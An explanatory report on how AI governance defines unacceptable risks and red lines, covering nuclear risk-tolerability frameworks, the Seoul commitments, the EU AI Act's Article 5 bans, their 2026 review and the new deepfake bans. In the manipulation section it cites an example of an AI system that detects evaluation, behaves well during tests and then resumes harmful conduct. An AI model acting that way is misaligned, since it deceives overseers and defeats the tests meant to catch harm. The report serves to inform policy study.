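# How AI governance defines unacceptable risks, intolerable risks and red lines

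## What does it mean to call an AI risk unacceptable?

Since 2024, lawmakers, technology companies and scientists have each tried to define which risks from artificial intelligence nobody should take. The European Union's AI Act has a category of "unacceptable risk". Companies that signed commitments in Seoul promised to state the point at which a risk becomes "intolerable". Researchers and campaigners ask governments for "red lines". The three phrases come from different traditions, though people often use them interchangeably. Someone who uses one of them may be ruling out a use of AI, a type of model, a disaster or a level of danger.

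### Risk as likelihood and severity

Safety regulators use "risk" to mean the combination of how likely a harm is and how bad it would be. Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), explained this idea to the public in *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1988, revised 1992). Its example was a steeplechaser approaching a high fence. An onlooker who calls the jump risky usually means that a fall would be nasty, not that it is likely. HSE wrote that estimating a risk requires considering the event, its probability and the severity of its consequences. A figure such as one in a million means little unless we know what the event is, who faces it and over what period.

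*Risk-informed regulatory decision-making* (2024), a framework from Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), defines a hazard as something with the potential to cause harm, and risk as the chance that the harm occurs. Radioactive fuel is a hazard wherever it is kept, but the risk depends on the walls, the cooling and the people in charge. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) makes much the same distinction for AI, treating a model's capabilities as a source of risk rather than a risk in themselves. For example, whether a model that can find flaws in software leads to damage depends on who gets hold of it, what they attack and how well the target is defended.

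Some risk managers define "risk" more loosely. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) contrasts two international standards. ISO 31000, written for organisations of every kind, defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, which covers a delayed product launch and even a lucky break. ISO/IEC Guide 51, written for safety, covers only the probability and severity of harm. The paper gives priority to the safety definition for the most capable AI models. That definition matters here because the broader one could let a company weigh danger to the public on the same scale as danger to its own plans.

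### Unacceptable, tolerable and broadly acceptable

Regulators had terms for ruling out risks long before anyone applied them to AI. In 1986 Sir Frank Layfield, who had led the public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station, recommended that Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) publish guidelines on how much risk from such stations was tolerable. HSE responded with an approach that divides risks into three zones. It regards the highest risks as unacceptable. It regards the lowest as broadly acceptable and seldom spends effort on them. The risks in between are tolerable, but an operator may run them only after reducing them as low as is reasonably practicable.

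"Tolerable" is a weaker word than "acceptable". People who tolerate a risk, in HSE's sense, put up with it for some benefit, trust that someone is controlling it properly, and expect it to be reduced further when possible. "Reasonably practicable" is a legal test. An operator must take a further precaution unless the money, time or trouble involved is grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove. ONR has no formula for "grossly", but for high risks it starts from a factor of ten. Roughly, then, an operator facing a high risk could not reject a measure that averts £1 million of harm merely because it costs £5 million.

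ONR's 2014 safety assessment principles, revised in 2020, set numerical boundaries between the zones. The upper boundary is a 1 in 10,000 chance of death per year for a member of the public and 1 in 1,000 for workers, who are paid to be there. The lower boundary is 1 in a million per year for both groups. For comparison, HSE put a woman's average chance of dying from having a child at about 1 in 13,000, and the yearly chance of dying in a gas fire or explosion at home at about 1 in a million.

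These figures are one person's yearly risk from everything on the site, not the accident rate of a single reactor. ONR calculates that a facility that only just met the separate limits for accidents at a single facility would expose a person outside the site to a risk of about 1 in 100,000 a year, a tenth of what the regulator tolerates from the whole site.

A larger disaster has to be less likely. For accidents that kill 100 people or more, at once or eventually, ONR sets the upper boundary at 1 in 100,000 per year for the site and the lower one at 1 in 10 million. Each figure is a risk threshold, meaning a limit stated as the likelihood of a harm of a given severity. A threshold needs both parts because a likelihood is meaningless unless the harm is specified, and no engineer can guarantee that an accident that kills 100 people will never happen.

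Even in this tradition, ONR allows "unacceptable" risks in exceptional circumstances. At some storage facilities with a large hazard, for example, shutting down would not reduce the risk. An operator above the upper boundary may continue if it can show that no reasonably practicable step would reduce the risk in the short term, but ONR then expects a plan to reduce it as soon as possible. Apart from certain limits on radiation doses, the numbers are ONR's policy, not law. The law requires operators to reduce risk as far as is reasonably practicable in every zone. ONR also warns its inspectors against arguing over small numerical differences, because a slight change that moves an estimate across a boundary does not make a dangerous plant safe.

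The method has two limits that matter for AI. First, ONR does not apply these numbers to sabotage or theft, because attacks planned by an intelligent adversary don't lend themselves to numerical estimates as pump failures do. Much of the worry about AI concerns such adversaries. Second, nuclear engineers can list most of the ways a plant might fail, but Jackson and colleagues point out that nobody can draw up a full list for a general-purpose AI model (one that can perform many different tasks), because it works in open-ended settings.

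The British framework is under review. The *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (2025) argued that the government, rather than individual regulators, should define the national standard for tolerable risk, and ministers have since told the UK Parliament that they will convene an independent expert panel on the framework. ONR's consultation draft of *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026) keeps 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million as the boundaries for accidental deaths among the public. In its July *Consultation Document* (2026), the regulator planned to publish the final principles by the end of the year and to update its risk framework after the panel reported.

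### Practices, capabilities, outcomes and levels of risk

HSE's first test for any industrial risk was whether it was "so great or the outcome so unacceptable that it must be refused altogether". The test has two grounds for refusal, the size of the risk and the nature of the outcome. Rules about AI add two more, the practice (what people do with a system) and the capability (what a model can do).

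Suppose an AI model might help someone make a biological weapon. A parliament could ban the practice by making it an offence to offer or use an AI system for that purpose. A court would then decide what the accused did, without having to estimate anyone's chance of dying. A developer could instead set a limit on the model's capability, called a capability threshold. If tests show that the model gives a beginner real help with making a dangerous pathogen, the developer holds it back or adds safeguards, which are measures that lower the chance or severity of harm. The threshold is a stand-in for the risk, which is much harder to measure.

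Governments could also agree that a particular outcome, such as an engineered pandemic, must never happen, but this would leave open who has to do what to prevent it. Or a regulator could cap the risk, as nuclear regulators do, for instance by setting a maximum yearly probability of an AI-assisted attack that kills 100 people. Someone would have to estimate that probability to apply the cap.

The four do not always occur together. A firm can break a ban on a practice without harming anyone, and a model can pass a capability threshold but never be used. Two equally capable models can carry very different risks if one company monitors every user while another lets anyone download its model and remove the safeguards. A less capable model used by millions of people may be more dangerous than a stronger one available only to a few vetted researchers. For this reason, Jackson and colleagues are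 uneasy about the thresholds that AI companies have published, which mostly describe capabilities in words. They think a phrase such as "meaningful uplift" towards a biological weapon identifies the right concern but lacks the numbers needed for consistent enforcement.

A red line is a limit on what AI systems may do, or on what people may use them for, that is meant to hold regardless of the benefits. In the tolerable zone of nuclear regulation, by contrast, risks are accepted only because of the benefits. A post on the OECD's AI website, *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, divides red lines into those on uses and those on behaviours. A ban on mass surveillance in public spaces is a limit on use, because it forbids people to deploy a system that way even if the system is capable of it. A limit on behaviour applies to the design of the system, which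 must, for example, refuse every request for help with a biological weapon, even when a user tries to trick it. This kind of limit also differs from a capability threshold, because a model may be able to help and still reliably refuse.

### Three approaches since 2024

The EU's AI Act is a law, adopted by the European Parliament and the Council of the EU in 2024 as Regulation 2024/1689. It binds both the companies that supply AI systems and the organisations that use them professionally. Under "unacceptable risk", the Act bans a list of practices, including social scoring and some police uses of live face recognition, because they violate fundamental rights and the Union's values. A separate category, "systemic risk", covers large-scale dangers from the most capable general-purpose models. For these, the Act imposes duties on developers but does not ban the models.

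The Seoul commitments are promises that AI companies made at a summit in South Korea in May 2024, and no court can enforce them as law. Jackson and colleagues count 16 developers at the start, while the later OECD post gives the number as 20. Each company promised to set out for itself when a severe risk from frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models of the day) would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated. Many have since published safety frameworks, which are policies that state which dangers a company tests for and what it does when a model reaches a threshold. At the same summit, 27 countries and the EU signed a separate ministerial statement on identifying risk thresholds for such models.

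Scientists' calls for red lines have no legal force. In 2024 leading researchers from China and Western countries, meeting as the International Dialogues on AI Safety, called for red lines on AI development. On 22 September 2025 a wider coalition launched the Global Call for AI Red Lines, backed by more than 200 prominent people, including former heads of state and Nobel laureates, and more than 50 organisations. The coalition asked governments to reach an international political agreement on red lines by the end of 2026.

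A rule written under one of these approaches may not cover the risks another was written for. The AI Act bans some police uses of live face recognition in public places because they affect the rights of everyone who walks past, however accurate the cameras are. A company's safety framework would hardly apply to such uses, because ordinary face-matching software is not a frontier model and nobody expects it to cause a mass-casualty disaster. Company frameworks are meant to catch dangers such as a general-purpose chatbot that talks a user through making a pathogen. But the AI Act's bans, as the OECD post lists them, concern manipulation, the exploitation of vulnerable people, social scoring and the biometric sorting or identification of people, and none of them mentions weapons.

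## What does the EU AI Act ban as an unacceptable risk, and why?

The AI Act sorts AI systems into four risk categories. It bans those that pose an unacceptable risk to fundamental rights and the Union's values. High-risk systems, such as those that help decide who gets a loan or a welfare benefit, are legal if they meet requirements such as human oversight and good-quality data. For a third category, which includes chatbots and deepfakes, the Act requires that people be told they are dealing with AI. The remaining systems pose little or no risk, and the Act does not regulate them.

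Article 5 of the EU AI Act contains the bans. The original eight, lettered (a) to (h), have applied since 2 February 2025. Two more, on non-consensual sexual deepfakes and child abuse material, took effect on 2 December 2026 (Jarovsky, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, 2026). The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) are the fullest guide to the original eight, with about 135 pages of definitions and examples. The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the EU can settle what Article 5 means.

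Each ban covers something people do with an AI system. Seven apply both to providers, who develop a system and supply it in the EU, and to deployers, who use it professionally. An agency that builds a system for its own use is both. The eighth, on live face recognition by police, applies only to use, so companies may still sell the software. A deployer that uses a system in a banned way, such as an employer that tracks its workers' emotions, breaks the law even if its contract with the provider ruled out that use.

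The bans also apply to general-purpose systems such as chatbots. The European Commission expects providers of these systems to build in safeguards against prohibited uses they can reasonably foresee, as far as this is feasible and proportionate.

### The reason for the bans

EU laws open with numbered paragraphs, called recitals, that give the lawmakers' reasons. *Recital 28 Prohibition of harmful and misused practices*, reproduced on ai-act-law.eu, explains the AI Act's bans. It mentions AI's many beneficial uses, but describes manipulation, exploitation and social control as abuses that contradict human dignity, freedom, equality, democracy and the rule of law. It also cites rights in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, including privacy, data protection, non-discrimination and the rights of the child.

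The European Commission puts the point more strongly, writing that these practices "by their inherent nature violate fundamental rights and Union values". Germany's federal network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, uses almost the same words in *Prohibited practices*. While a nuclear regulator objects to a reactor only when the danger is too great, on this view the banned AI practices are wrong in themselves, and nobody needs to calculate how often they injure someone.

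The recitals on particular bans also rely on more practical arguments. Lawmakers doubted that emotion recognition works, because people express feelings differently across cultures and situations. They worried that errors in live face recognition would affect people unequally by age, sex and ethnic origin. Better technology could weaken those arguments, but not the others, such as the worry that constant surveillance discourages people from joining a demonstration.

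The phrase "by their inherent nature" also fits some of the bans better than others. Regulators have to prove quite different things for different bans, including harm for two of them.

### Manipulation and exploitation

Article 5(1)(a) bans AI systems that manipulate people in harmful ways. The ban concerns subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that have the aim or effect of materially distorting someone's behaviour. This means appreciably impairing the person's ability to make an informed decision and leading them to make a choice they would not otherwise have made. The choice must also cause significant harm to someone, or be reasonably likely to, with a plausible causal chain linking the technique to the choice and the choice to the harm.

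A provider can break the ban on manipulation without intending to. In one of the European Commission's examples, a provider designs a well-being chatbot to encourage healthy habits, but the chatbot exploits users' weaknesses and urges them to exercise without rest or water. The ban applies if the provider could reasonably expect some users to obey and suffer a heart attack, and took no suitable precautions. The ban also covers manipulation that a system learns in training rather than from a human designer. The Commission mentions a system that detects when it is being evaluated, behaves well during the test and then resumes its old conduct. Such a system may be illegal if significant harm is reasonably likely. A chatbot that merely gets facts wrong is usually not illegal, provided that users know its limits, it has appropriate safeguards and nobody uses it for something as sensitive as health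 care or elections.

The harm may be physical, psychological or financial. To judge whether it is significant, regulators consider how severe it is, how many people it affects, how vulnerable they are, how long it lasts and whether it can be reversed. A serious injury or the destruction of property would count as significant, but a bruise normally would not. Like a safety regulator's risk test, this one considers likelihood and severity, but it doesn't use numbers. It also takes account of precautions, so the same chatbot could be legal with good safeguards and illegal without them.

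Article 5(1)(b) protects people who are easier to exploit because of their age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. Again, the ban applies only if the system distorts their behaviour and causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. But a regulator does not have to identify a manipulative technique or show that the system appreciably impaired the victim's ability to make an informed decision, because these people may already have been less able to resist. The European Commission gives the example of an AI-powered toy that rewards a child with virtual praise for increasingly dangerous challenges, such as climbing furniture or handling sharp objects.

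The ban on exploiting vulnerabilities covers only the kinds of vulnerability it lists. Extreme poverty counts, and debt, temporary unemployment or being a migrant may count too. Loneliness does not, because anyone can be lonely, although a companion app that takes advantage of lonely people might still fall under the ban on manipulation. A system that disadvantages poor people by accident does not automatically exploit them, but its provider may be exploiting them if it knows that the system unlawfully discriminates against them and that significant harm is likely, and does nothing about it.

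### Social scoring and the welfare office

Article 5(1)(c) bans social scoring, in which an AI system evaluates or classifies people over a period of time based on their social behaviour or personal characteristics, and the resulting score leads to detrimental or unfavourable treatment. For the ban to apply, that treatment must either occur in a social context unrelated to the one the data came from, or be unjustified or out of proportion to what the person did. The ban covers companies as well as governments. In one of the European Commission's examples, a municipality scores its residents' trustworthiness and withdraws benefits from people who return library books late or put their rubbish out on the wrong day.

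Few organisations would defend that. Detecting welfare fraud is harder to classify, because the state has a legitimate interest in paying benefits only to people who qualify. Suppose a welfare office builds an AI system to estimate how likely each recipient of a household allowance is to be cheating, and sends inspectors to those with the highest scores.

The office has put the system into service by building it and using it for its own purposes, so it has the duties of both a provider and a deployer. The system evaluates individuals, and does so over a period of time if it draws on, say, two years of records. It relies on personal characteristics, a term broad enough to include income, family situation and address. Almost any fraud score would satisfy these first elements.

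An inspection by the office would count as "unfavourable" treatment even if it harmed nobody who is honest, because the term only means treating someone worse than others. The European Commission gives extra fraud inspections as an example. The ban can still apply when an official approves each visit, if the score plays a sufficiently important role in the decision.

The ban does not apply if the office uses lawfully collected data that bear on entitlement to the allowance, such as declared income, and the resulting treatment is justified and proportionate. The system would then normally count as high-risk and be subject to the corresponding duties. If the office also uses the nationality of a recipient's spouse, performance at work or behaviour on social media, the European Commission considers the system prohibited, because those data come from contexts with no apparent connection to benefit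 fraud. Combining them with relevant data does not exempt the system. The Commission also gives the example of a tax authority whose scoring is illegal because it selects returns for inspection using taxpayers' social habits as well as their income and property.

The AI Act bans social scoring that leads to disproportionate treatment, even if the data are relevant. The European Commission gives the example of a tax authority that profiles parents for childcare benefit fraud, using criteria such as low income and dual nationality. The authority stops many families' payments, demands back what they have received and refuses them the usual arrangements for paying off debts. The Commission cites the Dutch childcare benefits scandal as a similar case. It considers such scoring illegal both because it uses unrelated data and because it treats people disproportionately.

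Some data, such as a recent change of address, fall in between. A move might help show who lives in a household, but it might also single out migrants or people who cannot keep a tenancy. The guidelines leave such questions to case-by-case assessment. If a regulator investigates, the provider and the deployer have to show that the data were relevant and the treatment justified, so the welfare office has a reason to record why it chose each variable.

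### Predicting crime, reading emotions and sorting people by their bodies

Three other bans concern conclusions that AI systems draw about individuals. They apply without proof that a conclusion was false or harmed anyone.

Article 5(1)(d) bans systems that rely solely on profiling or on personality traits and characteristics to assess or predict the risk that a person will commit a crime. Lawmakers reasoned that people should be judged on what they have done. The European Commission gives the example of a police system that predicts terrorism from people's age, nationality, address, type of car and marital status. The ban might also apply to the welfare office if it were predicting criminal fraud rather than administrative irregularities.

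The ban on predicting whether a person will commit a crime applies only when the prediction is based "solely" on profiling or personality traits. Police may use AI to support a human assessment that already rests on objective, verifiable facts linked to a crime, such as two suspects' conversations about buying guns on the dark web. They cannot avoid the ban by adding a token fact to a profile, because the European Commission says any additional elements must be "real, substantial and meaningful". Predicting where burglaries will happen is generally outside the ban, since it does not assess an individual, but it may be banned if police use a neighbourhood's score to profile someone who lives there.

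Article 5(1)(f) bans systems that infer emotions or intentions from biometric data in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. Biometric data include faces, voices, gestures and typing rhythm. Lawmakers chose these settings because employees and students have little power to object. For example, a call centre may not use voice recognition to track its employees' anger, but it may use the same software to track its customers' anger, perhaps to help staff cope with them, because the customers are not at work.

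Several other distinctions matter to employers:

- Software that detects anger in the wording of an email is outside the ban, because text is not biometric data. Software that infers anger from the way someone types is inside it.
- Tiredness is a physical state, not an emotion, so a system may warn a lorry driver who is nodding off.
- "Safety" means protecting life and health. Preventing theft does not qualify.
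- General monitoring for stress or burnout remains illegal, even if the employer means well.

Article 5(1)(g) bans systems that use biometric data to sort individuals by race, religious or philosophical beliefs, political opinions, union membership, sexual orientation or sex life. A social media platform would break this ban if it analysed users' photographs to guess their politics and send them matching political messages. A system can be banned even if it does not work, since the European Commission's examples include one that merely claims to deduce people's religion from their faces or tattoos. The ban does not stop developers from labelling lawfully acquired images, for instance to check that a training set represents ethnic groups fairly.

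### Collecting faces

Article 5(1)(e) bans AI systems that create or expand face recognition databases through untargeted scraping, which means indiscriminately copying facial images from the internet or CCTV footage. The ban applies before anyone has identified or judged a person. The European Commission gives the example of a company whose software searches social media for photos of faces, converts each face into a mathematical representation and lets customers upload a picture to find a match.

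The ban on untargeted scraping applies if the resulting database can be used for face recognition, even if nobody has searched it or proved that it led to a wrongful arrest. Lawmakers said they were concerned about the "feeling of mass surveillance" and the risk of gross violations of privacy. Posting a picture of oneself does not count as agreeing to be in such a database. Respecting websites' requests not to be scraped does not exempt a company, because its collection is still untargeted.

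The ban on untargeted scraping of faces does not cover looking for images of one particular criminal, which counts as targeted, or scraping faces to train a model that generates pictures of fictitious people. A company that built its database before February 2025 and has not expanded it by scraping since then is subject only to other laws, mainly on data protection.

### When police may use live face recognition

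The last of the original bans, Article 5(1)(h), is the most heavily qualified. It forbids using real-time remote biometric identification for law enforcement in publicly accessible places. In practice this usually means cameras that compare the faces of passers-by with a watchlist, though the definition also covers recognition by voice or gait. Passport gates are outside the ban because travellers step up to them knowingly, so the identification isn't remote. Shops, stadiums and railway stations count as publicly accessible even if visitors need a ticket, but prisons and border control areas do not.

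"Real-time" means without significant delay. As a rule of thumb, the European Commission considers a delay significant at least when the person has probably left the place. The ban applies if police scan everyone entering a concert, but not if they film the audience and run the footage through the software after a crime. The Act attaches extra safeguards to such later searches.

The Act allows police to use live recognition for three purposes, and only where strictly necessary. They may use it to search for missing people and for victims of abduction, human trafficking or sexual exploitation. They may use it to prevent a specific, substantial and imminent threat to life or physical safety, or a genuine present or foreseeable threat of a terrorist attack. They may also use it to locate or identify a suspect in one of 16 listed categories of crime, including murder, rape, drug trafficking and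 armed robbery, if the offence carries a maximum sentence of at least four years in the country concerned. Police may not use it to identify a shoplifter, because shoplifting is not on the list.

Even for a permitted purpose, police may use the system only in a country that has passed a law authorising such use. The police force must assess the effect on fundamental rights and register the system in a non-public section of an EU database. For each use, it must then give reasons to a court or an independent administrative authority whose decision is binding. A prosecutor involved in the investigation would not be independent enough. The court or authority may approve the use only if it is necessary and proportionate, with strict limits on its duration, the area and the people sought.

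In an emergency, police may start using the system without authorisation, but they must request it within 24 hours. If the request is refused, they must stop immediately and delete all the data and results. No one may take a decision with adverse legal effects on a person based solely on a match.

The European Commission uses a city festival to illustrate the limits. Police cannot scan the crowd for anyone who might be wanted. If they have a photograph of a man wanted for drug trafficking under a European arrest warrant, and reasons to think he will attend, they may be able to get permission to look for him.

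Unlike the ban on scraping, this one explicitly requires police to weigh benefits against rights. They have to compare how serious, probable and extensive the harm would be if they did not use the system with the consequences of using it for everyone concerned. A red line is meant to hold whatever the benefits, so the ban is a red line only outside its three exceptions. Under opt-outs in the EU treaties, Ireland may also decide not to apply these rules at all, and Denmark may decide not to fully apply the bans on police use that rest on the EU's data protection powers.

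### What the Act leaves out

Article 5's bans do not apply to AI systems supplied or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, because the Act does not cover them. This exemption depends on the system's purpose, not on who supplies or uses it, so a private contractor that runs live face recognition for an intelligence agency is exempt. If a company sells the same system for both intelligence and police work, the Act applies to the company and to the police who use the system.

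The Act also does not cover research and development on a system before someone puts it on the market or into service. A laboratory may therefore study how subliminal messages delivered by AI affect volunteers. This exemption does not extend to trials in real-world conditions. In the European Commission's example, a municipality that wants to test face recognition in the streets at carnival must follow the rules for such systems, even if it uses volunteers, or use one of the Act's special arrangements for testing. Individuals who use AI for purely personal purposes are exempt from the duties of deployers, unless what they do is criminal. The bans apply to free and open-source software, which the Act otherwise treats leniently.

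Legal scholars and digital rights groups, including Access Now and European Digital Rights, have objected that exceptions and exclusions like these greatly weaken the bans. The Act still lets companies sell live face recognition systems that European police are rarely allowed to use. Police can also use face recognition to search the footage later. Emotion recognition remains legal outside work and education, including on shoppers and crowds.

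The Act's defenders reply that lawmakers balanced security against rights and defined the exceptions narrowly. Most systems exempted from a ban count as high-risk, and data protection and anti-discrimination laws still apply to them. This is a fair answer for police use, because the authorisation procedure is demanding, at least on paper, and the ban is complete in any country that does nothing to allow such use. The answer is weaker for national security, because an intelligence agency could scan the same station with the same cameras without any authorisation under the Act. Other laws would determine whether anyone checked its reasons.

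### Fines and enforcement

Breaking Article 5 carries the Act's highest fines, up to €35 million or, for a company, 7% of worldwide annual turnover if that is more. The percentage is higher once turnover passes €500 million, so a company with sales of €10 billion could be fined up to €700 million. EU institutions can be fined at most €1.5 million. Each member state decides whether, and how much, its own public authorities can be fined. This leaves a notable gap, because several of the bans are aimed largely at police forces and welfare offices.

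Companies have complained that the Act's terms are too vague given the size of the fines. The Act does not define "significant harm", "purposefully manipulative techniques" or an "unrelated" social context. The European Commission wrote its guidelines partly to clarify such terms, and they settle many everyday cases. For example, a bank may score customers on their income and debts, and an insurer may charge more to a driver whose tracking device records speeding, if the increase is proportionate. The Commission says that regulators should interpret the bans narrowly because the fines are so high.

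That reply only partly helps companies, because a court can disregard the guidelines and many of the examples come with a reminder that every case is different. But some vagueness is hard to avoid in a ban that people have an incentive to evade. If the law defined untargeted scraping too exactly, a company could collect one group's faces at a time until it had everyone's. The European Commission therefore treats such step-by-step collection as illegal if the end result is the same. Reading the bans narrowly gives companies more certainty, but it leaves more of the practices that worry rights groups outside the bans.

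National market surveillance authorities, which police product safety, are mainly responsible for enforcing the bans, while the European Data Protection Supervisor covers EU institutions. They can act on their own initiative or on a complaint from anyone with grounds to suspect a violation. If a case extends beyond one country, the authority must inform the European Commission and the other member states. The Commission can then decide whether the system is prohibited, so that a product isn't legal in one member state and banned in another.

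The enforcement powers that the European Commission gained on 2 August 2026 concern AI models, not the practices banned by Article 5. The Commission can now evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*, reported that on 1 September it sent requests for information to more than 30 AI companies. The requests covered safety, security and copyright, which fall under the rules on models. It is unclear whether any national authority has fined anyone for a prohibited practice.

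## How does the EU list of bans change, and what was added in 2026?

*Article 112* of the AI Act requires the European Commission to assess once a year whether to amend the list of prohibited practices in Article 5 and the list of high-risk uses. The Commission sends its findings to the European Parliament and to the Council of the EU, which represents national governments. It can add a high-risk use itself if neither body objects, but adding or removing a ban takes a new law, which the Commission can only propose.

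The first review was due in August 2025. The Commission missed that deadline (Bertuzzi, 2026, *AI Act's bans, high-risk use cases first review expected in April*) and adopted its findings on 20 May 2026. By then, Parliament and the Council had already provisionally agreed on two new bans, prompted by a scandal over sexual deepfakes rather than by the review.

### The test for adding a ban

The AI Act has explicit criteria for adding a high-risk use but none for adding a ban. For its first review, *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), the European Commission had to infer the criteria from the Act's rationale. It considers reopening the list only if two conditions hold. First, a new or emerging AI practice that Article 5 does not yet cover must undermine EU values or Charter rights. Second, other EU laws must leave a gap.

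To add a high-risk use, the Commission must consider the severity and probability of the harm, and show that the risk is at least as great as that of the uses already listed. Neither condition for a new ban mentions probability. This fits the Commission's view that the banned practices are wrong in themselves, although the Commission also expects "substantial evidence" that a practice is especially harmful and abusive.

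Under the condition about gaps, even an appalling AI practice could stay off the Article 5 list because another law deals with it. A practice's absence from the list therefore doesn't show that the EU finds it acceptable.

This condition counted against one member state's suggestion to ban AI designed to write or spread malware that might damage critical infrastructure, break into databases or threaten people's fundamental rights. The European Commission replied that existing laws, such as a 2013 directive on attacks against information systems, seemed to cover the risks sufficiently. It promised only to keep monitoring the issue.

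### What the first review found

Most of the member states at a meeting in May 2025 saw no need to change the list, and nine confirmed this in writing. Their main reason was that there was hardly any experience to learn from, because the bans had applied only since February 2025 and nobody could enforce them until August 2026.

The European Commission also held a public consultation between 6 June and 18 July 2025, mainly about high-risk systems, and received 547 responses. Slightly more than 10% of respondents proposed further bans. The Commission concluded that a significant number of the others considered the list of bans sufficient, but this is weak evidence of support because it counted everyone who skipped the question as satisfied.

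Some suggestions, such as banning AI-generated personas in political messaging, did not meet the Commission's threshold. The Commission marked others for monitoring, including addictive design and the use of emotion recognition on migrants. The Act treats this use of emotion recognition as high-risk, and the Commission saw no evidence that the high-risk rules would fail to protect people's rights. However, those rules did not yet apply, so such evidence was unlikely to exist yet. Lawmakers have since postponed the rules to December 2027.

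Finally, the Commission examined 3,791 incidents from January 2024 to May 2025 in an OECD database that draws mostly on media reports. Almost half were outside the AI Act's scope or sufficiently covered by other EU laws. About 30% deserved a closer look, and around two thirds of those, or roughly 750, either fell under Article 5 or were serious enough to compare with the practices it bans.

Two problems stood out among the incidents that Article 5 did not clearly cover. One was fraud, such as a scammer using a deepfake of a family member to ask for money. The European Commission thought the bans on manipulation and exploitation might already apply to this if the financial harm was significant. The other was AI systems that generate sexual deepfakes of real people, including children. The Commission found a potential gap here because those bans concern systems that distort their victims' behaviour,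 and using AI to "undress" a woman in a photograph does not manipulate her into doing anything.

The Commission's report mentions no proposal to ban catastrophic capabilities, such as the ability to help someone make a biological weapon. The report summarises the suggestions rather than listing them all, so someone may have proposed such a ban, but the closest proposal it describes is the one on malware. The Commission's method would also have given such a ban little support, because it excluded hypothetical incidents and covered only damage that had occurred or had been reasonably likely to occur. An AI-assisted pandemic that has never happened would not appear in such data, however grave the danger.

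The European Commission concluded that a more substantive evaluation of the bans would have to wait until they had applied for at least a year and common problems had begun to emerge. Its next assessment was due in 2026.

### Grok and the gap in the law

In late December 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI added an image-editing feature to Grok, its chatbot on the social network X. Briefly's *EU lawmakers deal to ban AI non-consensual intimate deepfakes* reports that within days people were using it to make realistic sexual images of real women and girls without their consent. AI Forensics, a Paris non-profit, estimated that users generated at least 6,700 sexual images between 5 and 6 January.

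A spokesperson for the European Commission called the content "clearly illegal". Digital Watch's *EU lawmakers push limits on AI nudity apps* reported that more than 50 members of the European Parliament (MEPs) asked the Commission whether existing law also prohibited "nudifying" apps, which can make such images. The Commission gave a partial answer in a March 2026 letter to the MEP Sergey Lagodinsky. According to Bertuzzi, it took the view that the AI Act's bans did not cover sexual deepfakes.

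Other EU laws covered part of the problem. Criminal law applied to child sexual abuse material and to some intimate deepfakes, and the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, required large platforms to deal with illegal content. But the campaign group AlgorithmWatch argued in *Perspectives on Article 5 AI Omnibus* (2026) that the Digital Services Act mainly concerns how such images spread. The group wanted the AI Act to ban the systems that create them.

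Lawmakers could move quickly because a bill to amend the AI Act was already under discussion. The Commission had proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI in November 2025 to simplify the Act and delay some of its duties. Parliament and the Council both proposed using it to add sexual deepfakes to the bans in Article 5. They reached a provisional agreement by early May, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on ‘nudification’ apps* (2026). Parliament gave its final approval in June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* press release.

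The result is the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which entered into force on 27 July. Its bans on sexual deepfakes and child abuse material have applied since 2 December 2026, less than a year after the Grok scandal began.

### What the new bans cover

Article 5(1)(ba) covers AI systems that generate or manipulate realistic images, video, audio or similar material showing an identifiable person's intimate parts or the person engaged in sexually explicit activities. It bans supplying or using such a system without the person's explicit consent. The consent must be freely given, specific and informed, and must relate to that particular generation or manipulation, so posing for a nude photograph would not count as consent to a deepfake.

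The European Parliament and Council drew several boundaries:

- The person must look or sound realistic, but the setting need not. A lifelike nude of a politician on the moon would count, while a cartoon of the same politician would not.
- A picture of someone in underwear is outside the ban if it covers their intimate parts and shows no sexual activity, even if it humiliates them.
- Changing the background or brightness of an existing nude is not "manipulation", under paragraph 1b. Making the picture more revealing is.
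- Doctors may use AI to depict a patient's body for diagnosis or treatment, exceptionally even without consent if the patient is unconscious in an emergency.

Article 5(1)(bb) bans AI systems that generate or manipulate child sexual abuse material, including wholly synthetic material. Consent is no defence. The only exception is where national law recognises that someone had a right to make the material. This exception can protect police officers investigating a crime, or testers checking whether a system complies with the ban.

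Lawmakers acknowledged that both bans restrict freedom of expression and the freedom to run a business. They considered the restrictions proportionate, partly because the ban on intimate deepfakes covers only realistic depictions of identifiable people and allows for consent.

### Why the condition on safeguards matters

Paragraph 1a limits both bans. A provider may not supply a system whose intended purpose is to make the prohibited material. It also may not supply a system made for another purpose if the system's design makes such material a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" without significant technical modification, and the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards to reliably prevent that outcome and to correct misuse. The full text is in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI*.

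Suppose a company adds an image editor to its general-purpose chatbot so that people can retouch holiday photographs, but anyone can also reliably turn a picture of a colleague into a realistic nude with a simple request. The company cannot legally offer the editor in the EU without adequate safeguards. If it trains the model to refuse such requests, filters the output and watches for abuse, the editor can be legal, even though the underlying model might still be able to produce the same picture. If users later find a phrase that gets around the filter, the company has to respond.

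Lawmakers made the ban depend on a system's safeguards. It can therefore cover dedicated nudifying apps and general-purpose products such as Grok, which prompted the law, without outlawing ordinary image generators just because they are capable of making a nude deepfake. The European Parliament and Council wrote that the prohibition should not stop providers from developing the technical capability to generate images.

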